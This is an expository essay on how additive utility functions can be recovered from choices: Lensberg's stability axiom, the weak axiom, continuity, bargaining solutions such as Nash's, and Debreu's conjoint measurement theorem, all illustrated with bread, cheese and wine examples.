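Economists had studied two-stage budgeting since the 1950s, when Robert Strotz described a consumer who first divides income among categories and then spends each allotment separately. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, credit Lawrence Lau with noticing that this description combines two ideas. The first is that the consumer has a rule for dividing income among categories given all prices, which is true of anyone with a well-behaved utility. The second is that the consumer can divide a category's money using only the prices within that category. William Gorman showed that the second holds for every category exactly when the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods in a category does not depend on quantities outside it.

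Stability is the second idea applied to every possible category. The amount of money a category gets may still depend on outside prices. In *Myopic Separability*, Kannai, Selden and Wei (2013) give an example with four goods in which the consumer always splits the money for the first two goods equally between them, but the amount to be split depends on the prices of the other two. In a second example, with slightly different exponents, the first two goods always get two-thirds of income, so outside prices do not matter at either stage.

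Earlier work had shown that if there are more than two categories, a utility for which every category can be budgeted separately must have an additive version. That result assumes a utility exists, whereas Lensberg starts from choices alone and so must also prove that one exists.

### From stability to the weak axiom

Lensberg first derives independence of irrelevant alternatives from his three axioms by adding a person to the group. Under this property, a solution that picks y from a set still picks y after the set shrinks, as long as y remains. Nash had assumed the property, and critics objected that losing good options might weaken someone's bargaining position even if nobody would have chosen those options.

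Suppose the group picks y from a set S, and let S′ be a smaller set that contains y and is identical to S near y. A newcomer joins whose utility can be anything up to 1. If the newcomer's utility doesn't reduce the utilities available to the others, Pareto optimality gives the newcomer 1. The others can still get any point in S, so by stability they get y.

In a slightly changed problem, the others' options shrink from S to S′ as the newcomer's utility rises over a last tiny stretch just below 1. The outcome stays close to the old one by continuity, and the others lose no options near y, so there is still no reason to give the newcomer less than 1. But with the newcomer at 1, the others face S′, and by stability they get whatever the solution picks from S′. This pick is the same however short the stretch is, and it must get arbitrarily close to y as the stretch shrinks, so it must be y. If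 S and S′ differ near y, Lensberg approximates S′ by sets that agree with S there and applies continuity again.

The weak axiom follows from independence. The inconsistent shopper from the first example bought (3, 6) in week 1 and (1, 9) in week 2. Now suppose that a third week has the budget and prices of week 1, but rationing also limits the shopper to ten items, the most the week 2 budget could buy. The bundles available that week are exactly those affordable in both earlier weeks, and they include (3, 6) and (1, 9). Since the shopper chose (3, 6) from the larger week 1 set, independence requires the same choice from the rationed set. By the same argument from week 2, (1, 9) must also be the choice. The shopper cannot choose both, so a shopper who satisfies independence never makes this pair of purchases. The argument needs choices from more than ordinary budgets because the rationed set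 has a kink in its frontier.

Independence also gives a boundary condition. If some prices approach zero while the budget stays the same, the shopper's purchases grow without limit. Otherwise the shopper would stop at some finite amount of a nearly free good and, by continuity, refuse more of it when it became free, which would violate Pareto optimality.

### The prices behind a bundle

The observer now needs the prices at which the shopper would buy each bundle. The inverse demand correspondence maps a bundle to all such price lists. Doubling all prices and the budget doesn't change what the shopper buys, so each list comes with all its positive multiples, which form a ray. The previous section assumed smoothness, so it could treat the prices behind a bundle as a single ray. Lensberg doesn't make that assumption and so has to find out how many rays there are.

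For any bundle with some of every good, there is always at least one set of price ratios at which the shopper buys it. We can find one for (2, 4, 1) by adding one good at a time. In a shop that sells only bread, a shopper with the money for two loaves buys two loaves. We then add cheese and vary its price relative to bread, always giving the shopper just enough money for two loaves and four pieces of cheese. When cheese is very cheap, the boundary condition implies that the shopper buys more than four pieces, and when it is very expensive they buy fewer. At some price in between, they buy exactly four and spend the remaining money on two loaves. Next we add wine, keep that ratio of bread and cheese prices, and adjust the wine price until the shopper, given just enough money for the whole bundle, buys one glass. They then have exactly the cost of two loaves and four pieces of cheese left,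 and by stability they buy those.

A bundle can have more than one ray if the shopper's tastes have a kink. Suppose the bread term of an additive utility is 2 ln x₁ up to one loaf and ln x₁ beyond it, and the cheese term is ln x₂. The marginal utility of bread then drops from 2 to 1 at one loaf. With cheese at 1 euro and just enough money for the bundle, the shopper buys (1, 6) whenever bread costs between 6 and 12 euros, but buys (2, 6) only when bread costs 3 euros.

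The weak axiom ensures that the set of supporting price lists is convex. Suppose the shopper buys x at two price lists, but at some mixture of the two, with just enough money for x, buys y instead. Then x was affordable when the shopper bought y, so by the weak axiom y was too expensive both times they bought x. But then y also costs more than x at any mixture of the two lists, so the shopper could not have afforded it. With two goods, the set is either a single ray or a wedge of rays, like the one between bread prices of 6 and 12.

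Wedges of positive width are rare. If the price ratio of two goods stays fixed while the budget grows, the shopper's purchases trace out a curve, by continuity, with one bundle for each budget. This curve has zero area. The width of a bundle's wedge measures the range of price ratios whose curves pass through that bundle, so adding up the areas of the curves over all price ratios gives the same total as adding up the widths of the wedges over all bundles. Since every curve has zero area, the total is zero, and almost every bundle has a wedge of zero width, which is a single ray.

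Lensberg extends this to any number of goods and locates the wedges. Each good has a set of exceptional amounts, with total length zero, and a bundle can have several rays only if it contains an exceptional amount of at least one good. In the example with the kink, one loaf is the only exceptional amount.

The observer now picks one price list for each bundle, which is called a single-valued selection. At (1, 6), the bread price could be anything from 6 to 12. At bundles without exceptional amounts, only the scale of the prices is left to choose, and Lensberg fixes it by making the prices add up to one. He shows that the selected prices vary continuously at these bundles. He also uses the boundary condition to show that no price gets arbitrarily close to zero while the quantities stay within fixed positive bounds. The observer uses both facts later to integrate price ratios.

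### Why other goods drop out

M₁₂ denotes the selected ratio p₁/p₂, which is the MRS between bread and cheese except at kinks. In general, this ratio could depend on all three quantities. Stability implies that if the shopper buys (x₁, x₂, x₃) at prices (p₁, p₂, p₃), they buy (x₁, x₂) at prices (p₁, p₂) when only bread and cheese are for sale. Away from exceptional amounts, only one price ratio supports (x₁, x₂), so M₁₂ must equal that ratio however much wine the shopper buys. M₁₂ therefore depends only on x₁ and x₂.

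Having a utility is not enough for this. The utility √x₁ + √(x₂x₃) gives

M₁₂ = √(x₂/(x₁x₃)),

which falls as the amount of wine rises. At prices (1, 1, 1) with 9 euros, this shopper buys (1, 4, 4). At prices (1, 1, 4) with 6 euros, they buy (4, 1, ¼). Both times they spend 5 euros on bread and cheese at a euro each, but they split it differently, so no rule for dividing 5 euros between bread and cheese can match both purchases. This shopper can still treat cheese and wine as a category, because M₂₃ = x₃/x₂ does not depend on bread. Stability requires the same for bread and cheese, and for bread and wine.

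The three ratios also obey a chain rule. If a loaf is worth two glasses of wine and a glass of wine is worth three pieces of cheese, a loaf is worth six pieces of cheese. This is true of any price list, since p₁/p₂ = (p₁/p₃)·(p₃/p₂). For a stable shopper it becomes

M₁₂(x₁, x₂) = M₁₃(x₁, x₃) · M₃₂(x₃, x₂).

The left side does not contain x₃, so the right side must give the same number for every amount of wine. The observer can therefore fix wine at a reference amount x₃° and write

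M₁₂(x₁, x₂) = M₁₃(x₁, x₃°) / M₂₃(x₂, x₃°).

The numerator depends only on bread and the denominator only on cheese. In an additive utility, they are proportional to the marginal utilities of the two goods. This separation follows from stability, which takes the place of Slutsky symmetry and requires no derivatives of the prices. Gale's demand function lacks this separation because its ratio of bread and cheese prices depends on wine.

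### Reading off the terms

To get the marginal utilities themselves, Lensberg picks a reference amount of each good, avoiding the exceptional amounts, and measures the other goods in bread:

g₂(x₂) = M₂₁(x₂, x₁°),
g₃(x₃) = M₃₁(x₃, x₁°).

Measuring bread in bread at the same amount would always give 1. He therefore measures it in cheese and converts the result back into bread at the reference amounts:

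g₁(x₁) = M₁₂(x₁, x₂°) · M₂₁(x₂°, x₁°).

The observer then integrates each g from the good's reference amount, and the utility is the sum of the three integrals.

Take the shopper who bought (2, 4, 1), and suppose that the observer has found these price ratios:

M₁₂ = √x₂/x₁ and M₁₃ = x₃²/x₁.

The chain rule gives the remaining ratio, M₂₃ = M₂₁·M₁₃ = x₃²/√x₂, in which bread has cancelled out as it should. With all reference amounts equal to 1, the results are:

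| Good | Marginal utility | Integral from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1/x₁ | ln x₁ |
| Cheese | 1/√x₂ | 2√x₂ − 2 |
| Wine | 1/x₃² | 1 − 1/x₃ |

Apart from a constant, the utility is

ln x₁ + 2√x₂ − 1/x₃.

At (2, 4, 1) the marginal utilities are ½, ½ and 1, in the same proportions as the prices 1, 1 and 2. The last euro spent on each good therefore adds the same amount of utility, and the bundle costs exactly 8 euros. Other bundles that cost 8 euros score lower:

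| Bundle (bread, cheese, wine) | Utility |
|---|---|
| (2, 4, 1) | 3.69 |
| (3, 3, 1) | 3.56 |
| (1, 5, 1) | 3.47 |
| (2, 5, ½) | 3.17 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 3.02 |

The conversion factor in g₁ is 1 here, but it can differ from 1 for other reference amounts. If the reference amount of cheese is 4, the ratio M₁₂(x₁, 4) is 2/x₁. Using this ratio alongside 1/√x₂ without the conversion factor would double the marginal utility of bread relative to that of cheese. Multiplying by the factor M₂₁(4, 1), which is ½, restores the marginal utility of bread to 1/x₁. Changing the reference amount of bread from 1 to 2 doubles all three marginal utilities, which only rescales the sum.

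The observer can now use the utility to predict purchases at new prices. If wine rises from 2 to 12 euros a glass and the budget stays at 8 euros, the shopper is predicted to buy about 1.50 loaves, 2.25 pieces of cheese and 0.35 of a glass of wine. Spending on bread and cheese falls from 6 euros to about 3.76, so it depends on the price of wine. But the shopper would divide 3.76 euros between bread and cheese in the same way if the shop sold nothing else.

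### Integrating across a kink

At a kink the observer had to pick a price from a wedge, so the utility might seem to depend on that arbitrary choice. In the earlier example, with cheese held at one piece, the ratio M₁₂ is 2/x₁ below one loaf of bread and 1/x₁ above it. At exactly one loaf, the observer may have picked any number from 1 to 2.

The integral from half a loaf to two loaves is 2 ln 2 + ln 2, or about 2.08, whichever number they picked, because changing the height of a curve at a single point doesn't change the area under it. There can be more than one exceptional amount, but their total length is zero and the selected ratios are bounded, so the picks at these amounts don't affect the integral.

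This is also why the reference amounts must not be exceptional. If the reference amount of bread were one loaf, the observer would infer the marginal utility of cheese from the bundles (1, x₂), all of which have wedges. The observer might pick the top of the wedge for some amounts of cheese and the bottom for others. These arbitrary picks would affect a whole range of amounts, so the cheese term could be wrong.

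### Why the sum reproduces the choices

So far the construction ensures only that the marginal utilities are proportional to the prices. The arcs of circles in the previous section also met this condition, but the chosen bundle there was the worst on its budget line. The weak axiom rules out such cases.

Suppose the shopper buys x when another bundle y is affordable, and draw a straight line from y to x. First suppose x and y contain different amounts of every good, so that every bundle z strictly between them has some of each. Since x and y were both affordable when the shopper bought x, so was z. The shopper would buy z at some prices, and by the weak axiom x must cost more than z at those prices. A small step from z towards x therefore raises the bundle's cost at those prices. For almost every z on the line, marginal utilities are proportional to these prices, so the step also raises utility.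 Utility thus increases all the way from y to x, and x has a higher sum than y. If x and y contain equal amounts of some goods, Lensberg can use stability to leave those goods out and apply the argument to the rest.

The three-good shopper can move from (4, 2, 1) to (2, 4, 1) by replacing bread with cheese one for one, which keeps the cost at 8 euros. At the start, adding cheese raises utility at a rate of 0.71, while giving up bread reduces it at a rate of 0.25. Halfway, at (3, 3, 1), the rates are 0.58 and 0.33. At (2, 4, 1) both are 0.5, so replacing more bread with cheese would not raise utility.

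A similar argument shows that the indifference curves are convex to the origin. At the prices where the shopper would buy a mixture of two different bundles, at least one of the two costs no more than the mixture, so the mixture has a higher utility than that bundle. The mixture is therefore always better than the worse of the two.

Even so, a term can have increasing marginal utility. Lensberg gives an example in which the bread term is e^x₁, so each loaf adds more utility than the one before, and the cheese term is ½ ln x₂. With both prices at 1 euro, a shopper who spends 1.18 euros buys one loaf and 0.18 of a piece of cheese, but one who spends 2.07 euros buys two loaves and only 0.07 of a piece. If the terms belonged to people in a group, the person with the bread term would get nearly everything once there was enough to share. Lensberg calls such a person an eventual dictator. A theorem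 by Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans implies that at most one term of the utility can fail to be concave. *On Debreu-Koopmans Theorem for Additively Decomposed Quasiconvex Functions with Applications* (Lara, 2026) states the mirror-image version, for functions to be minimised, in which at most one term can be nonconvex.

Further axioms narrow down the terms. If doubling everything that is feasible must double the choice, the terms are either all multiples of the same power of x or all multiples of ln x. The three-good shopper violates this axiom, because with 16 euros instead of 8 they would buy about 3.2 loaves rather than the four it requires. If rescaling one person's utility alone must also rescale the choice in the same way, only weighted sums of logarithms remain. Treating everyone alike then makes the weights equal, which gives the Nash solution again.

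### Feasible sets, numbers of goods and ordinary budgets

The chooser also maximises the sum when choosing from sets with curved frontiers. If z has the highest sum in such a set, a flat budget frontier through z separates the set from all bundles with a higher sum. The chooser picks z from the larger budget set below that frontier. The original set lies inside this budget set and contains z, so by independence the chooser picks z there too. Conversely, Lensberg shows that maximising an additive utility of this kind always satisfies the three axioms, so the axioms hold for exactly these choosers.

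The argument with the newcomer needs an unlimited supply of potential people, or goods. Lensberg found a longer argument that needs only three, so bread, cheese and wine are enough. It also assumes only bilateral stability, so the observer has to check only pairs of goods. *Stability and Collective Rationality* (Lensberg, 1987) states the theorem with this weaker axiom and describes it as an integrability result.

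An observer who sees only ordinary budgets cannot derive the weak axiom in this way, because neither the newcomer's problem nor the rationed week is an ordinary budget. For demand functions, Lensberg therefore assumes the weak axiom and the boundary condition, in addition to stability, continuity and spending the whole budget. The rest of the construction then works as before. He leaves open whether the weak axiom follows from the other four conditions, but notes that it does if every bundle has only one supporting price ratio for each pair of goods.

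## What each assumption contributes: monotonicity, continuity, the weak axiom and a third good

Lensberg's construction relies on several assumptions about the shopper. If we drop one of them, we allow shoppers whose purchases no utility explains, or for whom the construction gives the wrong utility.

### Spending the whole budget

Monotonicity, the idea that more is better, enters the construction through two conditions. The shopper spends the whole budget, and the boundary condition makes purchases grow without limit as some price approaches zero. Together these ensure that every bundle with some of each good is chosen at some strictly positive prices. All price ratios are then finite, and every term of the utility is increasing.

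Monotonicity fails if a shopper can have too much bread. Suppose their utility is ln x₂ − (3 − x₁)², where x₁ is loaves of bread and x₂ is the quantity of cheese. The shopper always wants more cheese, so they spend their whole budget, but they buy fewer than three loaves at any positive price of bread. They would choose (3, 2) only if bread were free, which would make the value of cheese measured in bread infinite. They would choose (4, 2) only if the price of bread were negative. An observer who sees only purchases at positive prices therefore can't tell whether the bread term falls after three loaves or levels off.

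Lensberg also gives a rule that wastes utility. One favoured person gets a fixed fraction of the most they could have, and everyone else gets nothing. If the fraction is a half and the favoured good is bread, a shopper with 12 euros buys three loaves at 2 euros each and throws the other 6 euros away. With 6 euros, the same shopper buys one and a half loaves. They could have had either amount for 6 euros or less, so the two purchases violate the weak axiom. Yet the purchases change continuously with prices and the budget, and they are stable. (Stability here means that when we hold the other goods fixed, the shopper gets back all the money not spent on those goods, including any they would waste.)

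We only need to assume that a stable shopper spends all their money when one good is for sale, because stability then implies that they also do so when there are several. Suppose they bought bread, cheese and wine and left a euro unspent. If we fixed the cheese and wine and let them spend the rest of the money only on bread, stability would require them to buy the same amount of bread and again leave a euro unspent, which the assumption rules out.

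### Continuity

To find prices at which the shopper buys (2, 4, 1), the observer raised the price of cheese until the shopper bought four pieces. Without continuity, purchases could jump from five pieces to three, and there might be no such price. Continuity also makes the selected price ratios regular enough to integrate. When the observer sees choices from all convex feasible sets, continuity helps to establish the weak axiom.

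Lensberg's discontinuous rule selects the worst efficient option according to a fixed ordering. For a shopper, the efficient options are the bundles that use up the budget. With bread and cheese, the worst bundle is the one whose smaller quantity is lowest. Ties go to the bundle whose larger quantity is lower, and any remaining tie goes to the bundle with less bread. If bread costs 2 euros and cheese costs 1, a shopper with 12 euros can spend it all on bread, (6, 0), or all on cheese, (0, 12). Both bundles have a smaller quantity of zero, so the shopper chooses (6, 0), which has the lower larger quantity. In general, this shopper spends everything on the more expensive good. If cheese costs 1 euro and the price of bread falls from 1.01 to 0.99 euros, the shopper switches from almost twelve loaves and no cheese to twelve pieces of cheese and no bread.

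The rule never wastes anything and is stable, but it violates the weak axiom. At prices (2, 1) the shopper chooses (6, 0), which costs 12 euros, when (0, 6) would cost only 6. At prices (1, 2) they choose (0, 6), which also costs 12 euros, when (6, 0) would cost only 6.

Some discontinuous rules do maximise a ranking. The leximin rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Suppose the efficient options for two people lie on a straight line from (0, 1) to (2, 0.99). The rule picks the point where both get about 0.995. If the second endpoint rises to (2, 1), the first person can get 2 while the second still gets 1, and the choice jumps to (2, 1). The leximin rule satisfies Pareto optimality and stability, but no utility function can represent its ranking. So continuity excludes some choosers who have a ranking but no utility function, as well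 as some who have no ranking.

*Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) shows that restricted solvability can replace continuity in Peter Wakker's 1989 work on additive utility, which starts from preferences between bundles rather than from purchases. Under this condition, if one amount of cheese makes a bundle better than a target and another makes it worse, some amount makes it exactly as good. Similarly, the observer who adjusted the price of cheese needed there to be a price at which the shopper bought exactly four pieces.

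### The weak axiom

A shopper can also pick the worst efficient bundle without any jumps, at least on ordinary budgets. The chooser in the earlier example with arcs of circles minimises the sum of squared quantities on the budget line. The demand function is

xᵢ = m·pᵢ/(p₁² + p₂² + …),

which, as we saw, violates the weak axiom. With 5 euros, the shopper buys (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1).

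This shopper spends the whole budget, and their purchases are continuous and stable. With 9 euros and prices (1, 2, 2), they buy quantities (1, 2, 2) and spend 5 euros on bread and cheese. If they divide those 5 euros again at prices (1, 2), they buy quantities (1, 2) as before.

The price ratios also pass the test for an additive utility. They are M₁₂ = x₁/x₂, M₁₃ = x₁/x₃ and M₂₃ = x₂/x₃, so they obey the chain rule, and no ratio depends on a third good. With reference amounts of 1, the marginal utilities come out as x₁, x₂ and x₃, and integrating them gives

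½x₁² + ½x₂² + ½x₃²,

apart from a constant. This function is additive and increases in every good, but the shopper minimises it. On the budget line for prices (1, 2) and 5 euros, the sum of squares is 5 at the chosen bundle (1, 2), 10 at (3, 1) and 25 at (5, 0).

The construction goes wrong because price ratios give only the slope of an indifference curve where it touches the budget line. This slope does not show whether the shopper has chosen the best point on the line or the worst. The weak axiom resolves this by giving the curves the curvature that makes the chosen point the best one. The problem returns once the observer allows for people who make mistakes.

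The violation also depends on the shopper being free to spend less than 5 euros. If they had to spend exactly 5 euros, they could not have chosen the other bundle in either case, because it costs 4 euros. Their purchases would then be consistent with maximising −x₁² − x₂² − x₃², the utility of someone who dislikes all the goods.

With choices from curved feasible sets, the observer would also detect this shopper because their choices are not continuous. On a quarter-circle frontier, all bundles have the same sum of squares. If we flatten the frontier slightly in the middle, the shopper chooses the middle, but if we make it bulge slightly there, they choose one of the ends, even though the two frontiers can be as similar as we like. Lensberg's 1987 theorem covers such feasible sets, so it does not have to assume the weak axiom.

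The minimising shopper violates the boundary condition, so the example does not settle Lensberg's open question of whether his other conditions imply the weak axiom on ordinary budgets. If the price of bread falls from 1 euro to 10 cents a loaf while cheese stays at 2 euros, this shopper, with 5 euros to spend, buys an eighth of a loaf instead of a whole one.

Lensberg noted that the weak axiom does follow when there is only one supporting price ratio for each pair of goods. With two goods, suppose the price of bread varies and the shopper always has just enough money for the bundle (3, 6). As before, they buy more than three loaves when bread is nearly free and fewer when it is very expensive, but now they buy exactly three at only one price. So they buy more than three loaves at every lower price and fewer at every higher one. If the same is true of every bundle, the weak axiom holds.

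Kinks make this harder, because several prices may then support (3, 6). The argument still works if those prices form an interval. But if they have a gap, the shopper buys some other bundle at the prices in the gap, which violates the weak axiom. Lensberg's proof that there are no gaps uses the weak axiom, so we can't use it here.

### Stability and a third good

With only bread and cheese, stability doesn't restrict choices, because it compares a shop that sells both goods with shops that sell only one, and a shopper who spends everything has no decision to make in a one-good shop. A two-good shopper can therefore meet all the other conditions and still have a utility with no additive version, such as x₁ + √(x₁x₂). Adding wine gives the observer the common standard of comparison that the chain rule needs.

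Stability is more controversial for groups than for shoppers. In *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, Driesen (2016) argues that what people accept in a negotiation may depend on the most each of them could hope to get. If one person leaves and this maximum changes unequally for the other two, their new deal is little evidence of whether the original deal was acceptable. Driesen therefore requires stability only when both maximums change in the same proportion.

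The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies this weaker condition. In the earlier three-person example, the third person's departure lowered the maximum the second person could get but not the first person's maximum, so the condition does not apply.

But the weaker condition no longer guarantees that a utility exists. If two people can divide one unit of utility in any way, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them ½. If the second person can receive at most ½, it gives the first person ⅔ and the second ⅓. Both divisions were possible in both problems, so no single ranking explains the two choices. Driesen accepts that full stability may be reasonable under other interpretations, and a shopper who decides alone does not negotiate.

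### Why one term may be convex

The example of the eventual dictator showed that one term can have increasing marginal utility. A similar case is the utility

exp(x₁) + ln x₂,

under which a shopper with 3 euros, facing a price of 1 euro for each good, buys about 2.95 loaves and only 0.05 of a piece of cheese. They still choose a mixed bundle because the marginal utility of cheese rises quickly as it becomes scarce. A swap of cheese for bread makes further bread more attractive, but it makes the remaining cheese more valuable still.

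If both terms had increasing marginal utility, the shopper would never stop at a bundle where the last euro spent on each good adds the same utility, because moving a little spending from either good to the other would raise the total. This is the idea behind Debreu and Koopmans's result that at most one term can be non-concave.

Even a single such term is acceptable only if the other term is concave enough. Debreu and Koopmans measure this with a convexity index, which Ararat, Bilir and Mastrogiacomo (2022) extend to more general spaces in *Decomposable sums and their implications on naturally quasiconvex risk measures*. That paper defines the index for functions to be minimised. Translated to utility, the index of a concave term u is the largest λ ≥ 0 for which exp(λu) is concave. If u is not concave, its index is the largest negative λ for which exp(λu) is convex. A sum of two non-constant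 terms has convex indifference curves exactly when their indices sum to at least zero.

If u = ln x₂, then exp(λu) is x₂ to the power λ, which is concave for positive λ up to 1, so the index is 1. If u = exp(x₁), then exp(λu) is convex over all non-negative amounts of bread only when λ is −1 or lower, so the index is −1. The two indices sum to zero, so the utility just passes the test.

Doubling the weight on cheese halves its index, so exp(x₁) + 2 ln x₂ is not quasiconcave. The bundles (0.1, 1) and (0.5, 0.762) both have a utility of about 1.105, but the bundle halfway between them has only 1.096. A shopper with this utility would prefer either of the first two bundles to the halfway one, so they would not buy the halfway bundle on any budget.

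Lara examines what structure a sum keeps when several of its terms break the limit. One example is a sum of the S-shaped value functions from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which are convex for losses and concave for gains. Such a sum keeps a star-shaped structure, meaning that moving in a straight line towards the worst available bundle never raises the total. This is almost automatic when the terms are increasing, and the shopper can still prefer extremes to mixtures.

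### How far the terms are unique

Suppose that u₁ + u₂ + u₃ and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ both explain all the shopper's purchases. At almost every bundle, both must give the same trade-off between bread and cheese, so u₁′/u₂′ = v₁′/v₂′. Rearranging gives

v₁′(x₁)/u₁′(x₁) = v₂′(x₂)/u₂′(x₂).

The left side depends only on bread and the right side only on cheese. If we vary the bread and hold the cheese fixed, the right side does not change, so the left side must be a constant c, which is positive because all the terms increase. The same comparison with wine gives the same c. Integrating then gives

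vᵢ(xᵢ) = c·uᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ

for every good. The factor c is common to all the terms, but each term can have its own constant dᵢ.

The last step recovers each term from its slope, which is impossible for some increasing functions because they are too irregular. It always works for concave terms. It also works for the one term that may not be concave, because that term's index is finite, so a suitable exponential transformation makes it convex.

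Rescaling the terms of the utility preserves the predicted purchases only if every term is multiplied by the same factor. The shopper who bought (2, 4, 1) with 8 euros had the utility ln x₁ + 2√x₂ − 1/x₃. Tripling all three terms leaves the predicted purchases unchanged, but doubling only the bread term changes them to about 3.35 loaves, 2.81 pieces of cheese and 0.92 of a glass of wine at the same prices and budget.

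We can use choices to express part of what it means for additive utility to be cardinal. The same shopper is indifferent between (1, 4, 1) and (2, 2.73, 1), and between (2, 4, 1) and (4, 2.73, 1). They would give up the same 1.27 pieces of cheese to go from one loaf to two as from two loaves to four. In any additive utility, the two increases in bread must therefore add the same amount, since each offsets the same loss of cheese.

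The shopper's willingness to give up the same cheese for each step is a fact about their preferences. But whether the two steps bring equal gains in utility depends on whether we write the utility as a sum, as we saw with x₁x₂ and its logarithm.

### Constant elasticity and Nash's product

The terms can still have many different shapes unless we add further axioms, such as homogeneity. For a shopper, this means that doubling the budget at fixed prices doubles every purchase. The price ratio behind a bundle is then the same after we multiply all its quantities by a positive number t. If g₁ and g₂ are the marginal utilities of bread and cheese, it follows that

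g₁(tx₁)/g₁(x₁) = g₂(tx₂)/g₂(x₂).

As in the uniqueness proof, neither side can depend on the quantities, so both depend only on t. This is possible only if the marginal utilities are multiples of the same power of x. Integrating them gives terms of the form

−(αᵢ/ρ)·xᵢ^(−ρ), or αᵢ ln xᵢ when ρ = 0,

with positive weights αᵢ and ρ greater than −1. These are the constant-elasticity utilities. When the relative price of bread rises by one per cent, the ratio of bread to cheese falls by about 1/(1 + ρ) per cent, whatever the budget.

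The table gives the purchases of a shopper with equal weights who has 12 euros and faces prices (2, 1):

| ρ | Each term | Purchase (bread, cheese) |
|---|---|---|
| approaching −1 | approaches x | approaches (0, 12) |
| −½ | 2√x | (2, 8) |
| 0 | ln x | (3, 6) |
| 1 | −1/x | (3.51, 4.97) |
| approaching infinity | no limiting term | approaches (4, 4) |

If the quantities are people's utilities, ρ measures how willing the group is to give up total utility for equality. When ρ is near −1, the rule resembles classical utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of utilities. As ρ grows, the rule approaches maximising the utility of the worst-off person, which Lensberg associates with John Rawls.

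The two limiting cases don't satisfy Lensberg's axioms, because both can have more than one best choice. With both prices at 1 euro, a shopper who maximises x₁ + x₂ is indifferent between all bundles on the budget line. Any rule for breaking such ties violates either Pareto optimality or continuity. The leximin rule, for example, breaks the ties in the Rawlsian case but is discontinuous.

Scale invariance is stronger than homogeneity because it also covers rescaling one person's utility alone. For the shopper, halving the price of bread must double the number of loaves and leave the amount of cheese unchanged. Doubling the quantity of bread must therefore halve its marginal utility, and multiplying the quantity of any good by any factor must divide its marginal utility by that factor. The marginal utilities are then αᵢ/xᵢ, so the terms are αᵢ ln xᵢ. With the equal weights that symmetry requires,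 their sum is a multiple of the logarithm of Nash's product.

Scale invariance is easier to defend for people than for goods. A person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, which describes their choices between gambles, has no natural unit, so a fair rule should not depend on the unit. For a shopper buying goods that have natural units, such as loaves, the axiom is a strong claim about how purchases respond to prices. In bargaining problems, scale invariance can also replace the continuity assumption. Lensberg shows that Pareto optimality, stability, scale invariance and equal treatment of everyone uniquely determine the Nash solution.

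The cardinal scale that comes from Nash's rule need not describe attitudes to risk. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) considers an arbiter who must give an indivisible item to one of two people, each of whom gets a utility of 1 from having it and 0 from not having it. Giving it to either person makes the product of their utilities 0. A coin flip gives each an expected utility of ½ and makes the product ¼, so Nash's rule ranks the flip strictly above both direct allocations. An arbiter who maximises expected utility would value the flip at the average of the values of the two direct allocations, which cannot exceed both. So the sum of the logarithms describes how the rule divides utility between people, but it is not a utility whose expected value the arbiter maximises.

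Peitler proposes rescaling each person's utility so that disagreement counts as 0 and the best feasible outcome as 1, then adding up the results. This removes the strict preference for the coin flip. But the rescaling depends on what is feasible, so the ranking can change from one problem to the next. Peitler therefore has to replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weaker axiom.

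## Either-or answers: additive utility without prices

Lensberg's observer infers trade-offs from prices, but in many choices some of what matters has no price. Someone choosing between two flats weighs the rent, the size and the commute, but there is no price per minute for a shorter commute. The observer can still ask which flat the person prefers. Suppose the observer can ask this about any two options, real or imaginary, and the person always answers accurately.

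Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, trace conjoint measurement, the theory of such answers, to economics and psychology in the early 1960s. They compare it with measuring length, which we can do by laying copies of a unit rod end to end. Satisfactions can't be combined that way, so conjoint measurement uses a change in one respect, such as rent, as the unit for measuring changes in another. The example is again bread, cheese and wine, but the goods could equally be the features of a flat.

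### Debreu's theorem

Gerard Debreu proved the central result in 1960. It assumes that a person's ranking of all bundles is complete (the person can compare any two bundles) and transitive, and that it meets three further conditions.

The ranking must be continuous. If bundles that are at least as good as y converge to a limit, that limit must also be at least as good as y (the upper semicontinuity we met earlier), and the same must hold for "at most as good". At least three goods must matter, meaning that changing the amount of each of them alone sometimes makes the person better or worse off. The ranking must also satisfy preferential independence, or independence for short. If two bundles contain the same amounts of some goods, changing those amounts in the same way in both bundles must not affect which bundle the person prefers.

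A ranking that meets these conditions has a continuous additive utility, unique up to a common scale and a separate constant for each good. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) states the theorem for any goods whose amounts form a connected space, which roughly means that the amounts can vary without gaps.

Independence is necessary for additive utility because amounts shared by both bundles add the same terms to both sides of a comparison. It plays the same role here as stability did for the shopper with a budget. The utility √x₁ + √(x₂x₃), which failed stability, also fails independence. When both bundles include a quarter of a glass of wine, four loaves and one piece of cheese give a higher utility than one loaf and four pieces, 2.5 against 2. When both include four glasses, the first bundle gives the lower utility, 4 against 5.

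People can have good reasons to violate independence. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, someone who likes variety prefers steak tomorrow if they eat pizza today, but pizza tomorrow if they eat steak today. They report that many authors blame such violations on a poor description of the options and would add variety as a separate attribute. But Debreu's theorem requires that every meal plan can be combined with every level of variety, and two pizzas in a row can't have high variety.

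### Measuring in equal steps

To find the utility, the observer looks for ties. Take the shopper who ranks bundles of bread and cheese by x₁x₂, and ask them to choose between (1, 2) and a bundle with one piece of cheese and b loaves. They prefer (1, 2) if b is 1.5, and the other bundle if b is 3. By narrowing the gap, the observer finds that the two bundles tie when b is 2. Starting again from two loaves, and then from four, gives two more ties:

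(1, 2) ~ (2, 1), (2, 2) ~ (4, 1), (4, 2) ~ (8, 1),

where ~ means "is exactly as good as".

In each tie, the extra loaves exactly make up for losing the second piece of cheese. So, as with the three-good shopper, going from one loaf to two, from two to four and from four to eight must each add the same amount to any additive utility as the second piece of cheese does. Amounts spaced like this form a standard sequence. If we set u₁(1) = 0 and u₁(2) = 1, then u₁(4) = 2 and u₁(8) = 3, which matches the base-2 logarithm at all four amounts.

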